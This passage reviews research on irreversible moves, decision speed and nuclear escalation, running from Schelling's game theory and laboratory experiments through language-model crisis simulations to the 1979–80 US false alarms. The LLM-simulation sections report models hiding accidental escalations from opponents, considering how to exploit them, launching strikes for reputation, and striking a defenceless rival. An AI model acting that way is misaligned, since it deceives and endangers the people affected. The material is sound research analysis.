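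If that probability is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If it is 0.8 for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1. In general, if *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, peace is stable only while each side's probability of a wrongful attack stays below 1 − *h*. In the example, the limit is 50 per cent. If surprise were worth 0.9, almost as much as peace, the limit would be 10 per cent.

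Schelling found that the fears of rational players do not gradually build up. If both sides' proneness to error is below a certain limit, each can see that the other has no reason to strike first, so there is nothing further to fear. If either side exceeds the limit, both attack. When only one exceeds it, the more reliable side attacks to forestall a mistaken attack, and the error-prone side, knowing this, attacks too.

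Schelling also let the two sides take turns. Each side then has to consider the total chance that the other will attack wrongly on any of its remaining turns, and the same limit applies to this total. If an opponent has a 0.1 per cent chance of error on each turn, the total passes 50 per cent at 693 turns. That takes almost two years at one turn a day, but less than 12 minutes at one a second. A faster tempo could thus make a rational government strike first before anyone had made a mistake. However, Schelling notes that the number of turns makes no difference if the overall risk is fixed rather than growing with each turn.

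Fears do compound if the players respond by becoming more likely to shoot, rather than by choosing the better strategy. Nervous people behave like this, and so do rational governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that demands less evidence before retaliating will miss fewer real attacks, but it will also respond to more false alarms. If it lowers its standard of evidence because an attack seems more likely, it becomes more dangerous to its opponent, who then has reason to do the same. Depending on the numbers, the two may settle at a higher level of risk or keep making each other more dangerous.

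Even if the two sides settle, both would be safer if both had demanded more evidence. In the symmetrical case, as long as a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, the best agreement that requires identical warning systems is for neither side to have one. But neither side could easily check an agreement to be more cautious, because it would depend on how long the other will wait to be sure. For an automated system, that waiting time might be a single number in the software, which the owner could change in seconds and the opponent could not see.

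Reciprocal fear also affects the bombers in the first example. Suppose that each time the commander sends them up on a false alarm, there is a 5 per cent chance that the opponent mistakes them for an attack and starts a war, with a loss of 100. The expected loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 6, so the commander must be 37.5 per cent confident that the alarm is real, rather than 9 per cent, before sending them up. The commander still needs much less evidence to send up the bombers than to launch the missiles, but most of the expected loss from a false alarm now comes from the opponent's reaction, and the commander may recall the bombers too late to prevent it.

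Schelling proposes reducing the danger of surprise attack by protecting the weapons that would retaliate. He compares an unstable balance of nuclear forces to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other but whoever shot first would probably survive. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with good aim, neither would gain much by shooting first. He adds that both would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

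In his model, this has the same effect as making surprise less likely to succeed. If surprise is worth 0.9 but each side has only a 50 per cent chance of achieving it, the limit on wrongful attacks rises from 10 to 55 per cent. Schelling argues that a side may gain by paying to improve its opponent's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

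Forces that can survive an attack reduce *w*, the commander's chance of losing the option by waiting. Schelling reckons that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival, and the safe bombers also don't have to be launched in a hurry. A gate on an irreversible action is therefore much easier to justify when the weapons it holds back can survive the delay. If they cannot, the gate may give the opponent a reason to strike quickly, much as traders may hurry to sell before an exchange halts trading.

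### Irreversible commitment as a threat

Irreversibility can also prevent a conflict. Schelling argues in his essay on bargaining that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will not pay more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Because he cannot cancel the bet, any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

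Nuclear deterrence has a similar difficulty. A government may threaten to retaliate against an attack, but once its cities are destroyed, retaliation may save nobody. An attacker might therefore hope that the surviving leaders would hold back. A machine that retaliates automatically would remove that hope, while requiring human approval would preserve it. A survey experiment has tested whether automation makes threats of retaliation more convincing.

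This argument supports irreversible commitments only if the opponent knows about them and they are hard to cancel. A commitment the opponent doesn't know about is, as Schelling says, a needless surrender of flexibility. Software is badly suited to making a commitment known, because rivals do not show each other their code. A secretly automated launcher would carry the full risk of an accidental launch without deterring anyone. As for cancelling, Schelling notes that the seller of the house could offer the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Similarly, if a government can update its launch software overnight, its opponent may expect it to back down.

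Schelling imagines two people who bargain over a sale by letter in a culture where a signed oath is binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, so both have a reason to hurry. But if both sign before either letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. The risk is greater when messages are slow compared with how quickly people commit themselves. Two automated systems that could each commit their government within a second, while the governments needed minutes to learn of it, would make such a deadlock much more likely.

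A threat can have an effect without being certain. Schelling argues that governments on the brink of war never fully control events, and that the resulting risk of all-out war influences an opponent even if nobody mentions it. He thinks creating this risk may be an important part of what limited-war forces contribute in Europe. If every dangerous step had to pass a reliable check, moving troops towards a border would carry less of this risk and might put less pressure on the other side.

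The benefit has to be weighed against the risk of accidents. Suppose an automatic response would cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would make war less likely overall only if its errors started fewer than one war every 200 years. A machine could reduce those errors by waiting for proof of nuclear explosions before responding, provided its weapons could survive them. This kind of deterrence can work even if the opponent expects a delay, as long as it believes that retaliation will come.

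### Long games with moves that players cannot take back

Most of Schelling's examples depend on a single decision. Economists have also studied long games in which players can never take back a move, but the best-known results concern irreversible cooperation, such as destroying weapons, rather than attacks.

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) analyse a game in which two players repeatedly choose how much to cooperate. Cooperation lowers the payoff of the player who offers it and raises the other's, and neither player can reduce their level of cooperation. Players therefore can't take back cooperation they have already given, but they also can't punish a cheat by withdrawing it. They can punish only by refusing to increase it further.

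The players therefore have to keep some cooperation in reserve, and cooperation grows gradually. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player's payoff in each round is the other player's level of cooperation minus half the square of their own. Their joint payoff is highest when both cooperate at level 1. If a payoff in the next round is worth 80 per cent of the same payoff now, the best they can sustain is to start at 0.4, move to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approach 0.8 without reaching it. They cannot get closer to 1 because the joint gain from another small step is almost zero near 1, while each player can still avoid the full reduction in payoff from their own step by holding back.

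Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as one application, since complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild. In the example, the limit of 0.8 equals the weight that the players give to the next round. If rounds came faster and that weight rose to 0.99, the limit would also rise to 0.99. Faster moves would then help two rivals disarm, as long as each could see exactly what the other had done.

That condition is essential. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, shows for a similar game that any smooth random noise in what the players observe, however small, makes cooperation impossible. In theory, the players never contribute anything. Inspectors who slightly miscounted destroyed missiles would introduce such noise, and more frequent moves might leave them less time to count.

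People in laboratories do not follow these models exactly. In *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played a repeated game in which they contributed to a shared good. Irreversibility reduced their contributions in the early rounds and made initial differences between the two players last longer. Imperfect monitoring reduced contributions persistently. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) used a different game, in which people built up a lasting public good, and found that they ended up with less of it when they could take contributions back. People may thus cooperate more cautiously at first when their contributions are irreversible, but still achieve more in the end.

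None of this shows what happens when attacks are irreversible, and simply swapping cooperation and attack would be a mistake. When cooperation can only rise, players can't punish an opponent by withdrawing it. They could still punish if hostility could only rise, but they could no longer reward an opponent by returning to peace. The unforgiving players in the previous section's arithmetic are closer to that situation.

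*Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games* (Lipman and Wang, 2000) studies a milder restriction, in which players can change course in either direction but each change has a small cost. The game lasts for a fixed time, and the length of each move varies. Suppose that switching costs 10 units and that cheating an opponent gains 1 unit a minute. If each move lasts an hour, cheating for one move gains 60 units, well above the cost of switching. If each move lasts a minute, it gains only 1 unit and is not worth the cost. A small switching cost matters more when moves are faster, because the gain from each move shrinks while the cost stays the same.

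Whether this protects cooperation depends on the incentive to punish. Suppose that cheating gains 1 unit a minute and switching to retaliation saves the victim 2. Cheating is worthwhile only if more than 10 minutes remain, and retaliation is worthwhile if more than 5 remain. Any worthwhile cheating would therefore meet with retaliation, so the two players can cooperate throughout. If the figures are reversed, so that cheating gains 2 units a minute and retaliation saves 1, a player can cheat with 5 to 10 minutes left and the victim will not find it worthwhile to respond. Both players foresee this, so cooperation breaks down just before that point, then just before that, and so on back to the beginning. Lipman and Wang prove that in this case neither player ever cooperates. Even in the first case, mutual refusal to cooperate is still a possible outcome.

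Making military systems harder to redirect may not calm a crisis, because a switching cost that discourages a first move against the opponent also discourages the response meant to deter that move. Lipman and Wang's argument depends on the game having a known end, since otherwise the players always have enough time left to recover the cost of switching. It may apply to a crisis with a deadline, such as one set by an ultimatum, but not directly to a rivalry that could go on indefinitely.

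## Experiments with errors in repeated games and simulated crises

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested whether players could keep cooperating when some apparent betrayals were accidents. At a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010, 384 people played a repeated game in which a computer sometimes reversed their decisions.

In each round, both players decided at the same time whether to pay 2 units to give the other a larger benefit, which ranged from 3 to 8 units depending on the session. Thirty units were worth a dollar. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, so a game lasted about eight rounds, and then everyone got a new partner. The computer changed one move in eight to its opposite in most sessions, and one in sixteen or none in the others. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they could not tell whether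 their partner's move was intended.

With an error rate of one in eight, two players who both mean to cooperate would get through eight rounds without an error only 12 per cent of the time. A pair who never forgave would therefore nearly always end in conflict. The table shows what people did when the benefit was 8 units.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Share of moves that were cooperative | Kept cooperating after the partner's first refusal | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
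|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Most people retaliated immediately after the first refusal when there were no errors, but about two thirds or more did not when there were errors. Many of them explained afterwards that they had thought the refusal was a mistake. An error rate of one in sixteen did not measurably reduce cooperation, but a rate of one in eight reduced it by about a quarter.

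Fudenberg and colleagues define leniency as not retaliating at first, and forgiveness as returning to cooperation after retaliating. Leniency stops an error from starting a conflict, while forgiveness shortens a conflict that has begun. If players who had retaliated had a 32 per cent chance of returning to cooperation in each round, their retaliation would last about three rounds on average, as the earlier arithmetic assumed for forgiving players.

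Leniency also earned more when cooperation brought a large benefit. With a benefit of 8 units and one error in eight, a player who retaliated only after two refusals in a row had an expected payoff of 29.7 units a game against the mix of people in the laboratory, compared with 24.0 for a player who never forgave and 21.0 for one who always refused. But with a benefit of only 3 units, always refusing earned the most, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of moves. Mistakes do less damage to cooperation when both sides gain a lot from it, as Zagorsky and colleagues had calculated for their fixed strategies.

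A player could have done slightly better still by refusing to cooperate in the first round, relying on the partner's leniency, and cooperating after that. Hardly anyone seems to have tried it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the sessions lasted 90 minutes and military rivals have years to look for such a weakness. The main experiment seems solid. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

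A refusal in this game cost the partner at most 8 units, or about 27 cents, and players could make up for any error in later rounds. People can evidently contain errors of this kind, even frequent ones, if they know that errors happen and have enough to gain from peace. No move could end the game, so the experiment did not test errors that do. It also did not vary the pace of decisions. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and used 1.3 seconds on average.

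### A nuclear crisis played by language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a crisis simulation with much the same kind of error and far more destructive moves. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

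On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. Eight were conciliatory, from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were non-nuclear measures, and ten were nuclear. Each action had a numerical value, from −95 for surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres, but the models received only the descriptions.

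The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. A lead of five points won the game.

Only actions from the lowest nuclear rung (125) upwards could go wrong by accident. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation. When an accident occurred, the program replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three rungs higher. It told the affected model that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result. The Harvard players also saw only the result of an opponent's error, but their errors could turn a refusal into cooperation, while Payne's accidents always led to a more escalatory action.

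Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent), on 46 turns in all. Payne set the odds, so these figures don't show how often real systems fail. After an accident, the program prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that the move had been unintended, but none ever told the opponent. Some considered exploiting the accident instead. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one of its accidents might make the opponent believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

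When an accident changed a model's move, the opposing model usually took the change as deliberate. After an accident had raised one of Claude's moves, GPT-5.2 wrote that the opponent "exhibits a consistent escalation bias". The participants at Harvard were more generous, but they knew exactly how often the computer would interfere, and only a few cents were at stake.

### Leaving a rung

Payne could observe the opponent's next turn for 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated in 25 per cent of these cases. After actions at or above the rung of a first tactical nuclear strike (450), the opponent de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text, but in 4 of 28 cases (14 per cent) according to a table in the appendix. These figures do not separate accidents from deliberate moves.

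No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions in the 21 games, not even a symbolic gesture when it was losing. The models sometimes became less violent, but the mildest action they took was returning to starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their decisions.

In principle, a government can easily reverse many of the nuclear steps on the escalation ladder. It can announce that it is no longer considering nuclear weapons, or aim its missiles away from a city. In the games, however, a side lost territory on any turn when it de-escalated and its opponent did not, and the models' reasoning also showed concern for their reputation. In a game against its own copy, Claude launched multiple tactical nuclear strikes after its reasoning had identified that both sides were in a dangerous spiral. Its stated justification was that if it backed down, "every rival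 worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

This is a serious problem for the strong form of the claim. If a reversible threat usually draws a more violent reply, and neither side then wants to be the one to withdraw, their ability to withdraw offers little reassurance.

Payne offers two explanations for the missing concessions. Training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their credibility. The rules of his game suggest a third explanation, because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so mutual restraint earned neither side anything. In the Harvard sessions least favourable to cooperation, refusing to cooperate paid best, but two people who cooperated still both came out ahead. Two governments that badly want to avoid a war have more reason to make concessions than Payne's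 players did.

However, the rules did not make a spiral inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in a dispute about alliance leadership, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went above the lowest nuclear rung, although one was slowly losing ground. GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint in its four games without a deadline against the other models, and lost all of them. Both sides could stay on a reversible rung as long as neither took advantage of the other's restraint.

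### Accidents near the top of the ladder

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. In one game it had chosen a "final nuclear warning" (950), which means preparing a strategic strike and giving the opponent a last chance. In the other it had chosen an "expanded nuclear campaign" (725). Some of the paper's footnotes describe full nuclear war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text and the appendix attribute it to the accident rule.

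The second case came on turn 19 of a 20-turn game that GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini. GPT-5.2's stated plan was several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed territory. The accident raised this by three rungs, to an attack on Gemini's capital and population centres. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation.

The final warning was the only reversible move that an accident made irreversible, because the expanded campaign was already a nuclear attack. The game's ladder mixes reversible and irreversible moves, as Kahn's does, and two threats that a player could withdraw are ranked above three kinds of nuclear strike.

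The table lists the nuclear moves that a player could withdraw and how far an accident could escalate each one. It also shows how often an accident would turn each move into a nuclear attack, assuming that jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely.

| Chosen move | Worst result of an accident | Accidents that end in a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125) | Nuclear threat | None |
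| Deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | Tactical nuclear strike | 1 in 3 |
| Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal (350) | Expanded nuclear campaign | All |
| Target major cities and demand surrender (850) | Full nuclear war | 2 in 3 |
| Prepare a strategic strike and give a last chance (950) | Full nuclear war | All |

At the same error rate, an accident is therefore harmless on the lowest nuclear rungs and fatal near the top. The number of rungs between a move and the next irreversible one works like a reversal window measured in steps rather than time. A player that issued a final warning five turns in a row, with a 15 per cent chance of an accident each time, would have a 56 per cent chance of ending up in a full nuclear war it had not chosen.

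To prevent the war, a gate would therefore have had to check the order that reached the missiles. A gate that checked only the model's decision would have treated the final warning as reversible and let it through.

Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, on turn 4 of a game against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had announced a final warning three turns running while gradually increasing its use of nuclear weapons, and Gemini concluded that the warnings were cover for an all-out strike. In the scenario given to both players, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated, which is close to Schelling's account of the fear of surprise attack. Warnings that GPT-5.2 could have withdrawn thus helped to provoke an irreversible attack. Because GPT-5.2 was also using nuclear weapons, this is weaker evidence against the strong form than a case in which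 one side had only issued threats.

### Deadlines are not tempo

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, though in half of them one side won outright well before that. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200, and its share of wins from zero to 75 per cent. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198.

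The deadlines in Payne's games limited the number of turns, not the time a model had for each decision, and Payne did not vary decision tempo. The results therefore do not establish that time pressure makes such systems dangerous. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. One deadline scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack and another of a plot to overthrow the government, whereas the games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

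If the deadline did matter, it was most likely because it made losing irreversible. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Waiting had become as irreversible as acting. A gate that delayed the strike past the deadline would have made GPT-5.2 lose, so a commander in the same position would be strongly tempted to bypass it.

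Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often these results would recur, and newer models have since replaced all three models Payne tested. Payne also had no human comparison group, so we don't know whether people given the same rules would have conceded more. The closest comparison is a wargame by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) about a conflict between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, summarise the wargame's result as showing that models can be more aggressive than national-security experts.

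### One decision at a time

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries in simulated conflicts. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five escalated at first, and some of the escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

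Payne's players used nuclear weapons much more readily. A benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which appeared in August 2026, helps to show why by removing the opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and a nuclear attack.

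In single decisions, the models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, which a government can withdraw, whereas nuclear use is irreversible. GLM, the model with the highest rate, threatened nuclear force in 22 per cent of its answers. Gemini had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

A 1.9 per cent chance per decision adds up over many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two players deciding on each. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of a nuclear attack, about 45 per cent of such games would include at least one. By Payne's count, 95 per cent of his games included tactical nuclear use. Repetition alone could explain a good part of the difference between the two studies, and the rest presumably comes from the opponent's moves, the scoring and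 the choice of models.

The models' advice was also unstable. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In some scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Because the rest of the scenario stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of framing than Payne's deadlines.

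In another study from August 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) examined the last step before a launch. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, on how hard to press its rival, Beta, on a scale from 0 to 10. At level 9, a player publicly arms its nuclear weapons, which it must do before launching them at level 10. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds, by the end of which Alpha was armed, and the model chose only the tenth and last move. Beta had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate.

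In one version, Alpha was already winning by a wide margin, so it could step back from level 9 without losing anything. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When Touchent gave the same instructions in Japanese, Gemini Pro's rate fell to 13 per cent and Sonnet's to zero, while GPT-5.2 still launched in 97 per cent of runs.

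GPT-5.2's behaviour in Touchent's experiment makes it hard to rely on the restraint Payne observed. In Payne's simulation, it stopped short of full nuclear war even when it was losing. In Touchent's, it launched unnecessarily against a defenceless opponent after being told that its leaders expected it to win. The setting was artificial, since Touchent presented the task as an academic game and did not mention civilians, but other models held back under the same instructions.

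Compulsory public arming is a simple gate, because it forces a reversible step before the irreversible one. It did not restrain most of these models. One reason is that only the model's own judgement could prevent a launch after arming. Touchent's design cannot show whether public arming helps in other ways, because no model decided whether to arm, and Beta had no chance to back down or panic between the two steps.

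Both studies also found that details irrelevant to the crisis could change the choice. In runs where Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when Touchent told it to reason in English, and 37 per cent of the time when he told it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English. These variations have a similar practical effect to acting on mistaken facts, even though the facts were the same each time. Like errors, they become more frequent at a faster tempo.

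### Are automated threats more convincing?

Schelling's argument about binding oneself implies that a threat should be more convincing when no person can stop it from being carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this with survey experiments in *Out of the Loop*. The journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), reports results for British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public.

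The respondents considered a future crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. In some versions, the threat relied on an automated launch system that could fire without further human intervention once someone had turned it on, while in others people kept control. All three samples gave at least some evidence that the automated threats were more credible, or made respondents more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz describe this evidence as somewhat inconsistent.

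If the effect is real, slowing down only the irreversible step has a drawback. The extra credibility comes from removing human control over that step, so a government that keeps human control there gives up some bargaining power to one that does not. The effect would also help aggressors, since the threat in the scenario protects an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They point out that the stock market recovered from the 2010 flash crash, but nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

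The experiments probably overstate what a real government could gain. Respondents could accept the scenario's premise that the Russian system was automatic, whereas a real opponent would have to wonder whether someone in Moscow could still switch it off. People answering a questionnaire also risk nothing by standing firm or giving in. The experiments compared human with automated control, not slow with fast decisions, so they cannot show whether the speed of a threat matters.

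### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these experiments varies the speed of decisions or whether players can undo a given move. A direct test would have to vary speed and reversibility separately.

An experiment could have two players face each other in a simulated crisis that lasts half an hour. They move once a minute in the slow version and once every five seconds in the fast one. Each move has a 1% chance of going wrong in both versions, so each player can expect 0.3 accidents in a slow game and 3.6 in a fast one. A strike takes 20 seconds to land, and in half of the games the player who launched it can cancel it before it does. A strike that lands does the same damage in every game, so that the effect of irreversibility isn't confused with the effect of severity.

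If the claim is right, the faster tempo should cause many more wars when strikes are final, but only a few more when players can cancel them. If fast games end in war about equally often in both cases, the danger comes from speed itself, or from how players react to moves that have not yet done any harm.

A further version would test the policy directly by letting players manoeuvre every five seconds but strike only once a minute. If 10 per cent of slow games and 30 per cent of fast games ended in war, the strong form of the claim implies that this mixed version would bring the rate back to 10 per cent, and the weak form implies a rate below 20 per cent. The experimenters could then remove the limit on strikes for one player and see whether that player wins more often, which would show how far an opponent can exploit the limit.

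When people play a faster game, they make more moves and have less time to think about each one. An experiment with software players could separate these effects by allowing a model the same amount of computation per move at either speed. The game would also have to reward both sides for avoiding war. Under Payne's scoring, players had so little reason to back down that the chance to cancel a strike might have made no difference.

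The experiment would also need many games. If tempo doubled the share of games ending in war from 10 to 20 per cent when strikes were final, but had no effect when players could cancel them, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 340 games in each of the four main versions. The total of about 1,350 games would require 2,700 people if each played once, seven times as many as took part at Harvard. Running the games with language models would be a modest project by the standards of Jensen and colleagues, and a smaller group of people could play the same versions to check whether they respond to tempo as the models do.

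## The record of nuclear false alarms and military mobilisation

In 1958 the US Air Force decided that its bombers should take off at the first sign of a Soviet attack, before anyone knew whether the attack was real. It could do so because the crews would turn back unless told to go on. In the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, its chief of staff complained to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, that early warning was poor, decisions were slow and nobody had the authority to launch the bombers on alert. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had complained in 1957 that crews ready within half an hour were of little use if a decision took two hours.

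Under the new procedure, called "Fail Safe", each crew learned before take-off of a point on its route to the target. In an emergency, SAC's commander would launch the alert force automatically. Each crew would fly to its point and continue only if it received a "go" word. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the crew also needed a confirming order, which normally only the president could give, and commanders could recall the aircraft at any time until it dropped its bombs.

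In tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. Strategic Air Command planned to have 157 aircraft on alert from January 1958, so in a real war about eight of them would have turned back because they missed the order. If crews had instead been told to attack unless they heard a recall, about eight aircraft would have flown on to their targets after a false alarm, assuming the same failure rate.

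The chief of staff did not want to treat missiles the same way, because he expected the new warning radars to pick up false targets and missiles "could not be turned back". He wrote that bombers could take off "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. The Air Force had automated bomber take-off, which it could undo, and left the decision to launch missiles to the president. The same reasoning is behind the earlier example, in which a commander needed 83 per cent confidence to launch missiles but only 9 per cent to send up bombers.

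*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) documents how the rule against launching missiles on warning alone weakened. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council still doubted that the United States would launch "irrecallable" missiles on a radar warning alone, and wanted sensors that would report actual nuclear explosions. By the 1970s, officials feared that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos, and launching them before they were hit seemed like a way to save them. The US war plan gained a special option for launching missiles under attack on 1 October 1979, 39 days before the warning system falsely reported an attack.

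### Eighteen months of alarms

On 9 November 1979, test software fed data from a simulated Soviet attack into the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* adds that missile crews went on their highest alert. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed an attack, and officials decided that they did not need to act immediately.

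It is unclear how sure NORAD officers were that the alarm was false. They later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. But according to a later publication by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the officers had an obvious interest in giving the more reassuring one.

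After more false alarms in June 1980, Hart and his fellow senator Barry Goldwater investigated the whole warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars then track the missile. Officers at four command posts discuss anything suspicious in a conference call, and can raise the call to a higher level if the threat persists.

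| Conference | Who takes part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

The duty officers held about seven conferences a day. They held so many because the sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. The officers held only one threat assessment for every 37 possible threats, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

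The four threat assessments had different causes. In October 1979, a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile launched from a submarine. In November, test software caused the second assessment. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed to threaten the United States. A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the fourth assessment on 3 June 1980.

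### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message laid out like a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Some of the details come from Hart and Goldwater.

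| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 submarine missiles at SAC, soon rising to 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which saw no launches |
| Under 2 | Missiles still on SAC's screen | SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| Soon after | SAC's screen cleared | SAC had the crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
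| 6 | 2,020 land-based missiles at SAC | The command posts looked for the source of the data |
| 12 | 200 submarine missiles at the Pentagon | The duty officer called a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed | He raised it to a threat assessment, and Pacific Command ordered its airborne command post to take off |
| 32 | No threat | The duty officer ended the conference |
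| 33 | No threat | SAC ended its alert, and the crews went back to barracks |

People could reverse every step they took in response to the false data. Near Washington, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Defense Department, the missiles then disappeared from the Pentagon's screens and the senior watch officer held the aircraft in place.

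The Pacific command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The delay in cancelling the order only wasted some fuel, but the same delay would have been fatal if the order had been to launch a missile.

The officers doubted the warning within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were being shown different attacks. The faulty chip was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages, but some of the sensors also reported directly to the command posts, so the officers could check the warning against data that had not passed through the chip. A false signal from the sensors themselves would have been harder to dismiss.

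NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warning recurred on 6 June. Engineers had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the president's airborne command post did not move.

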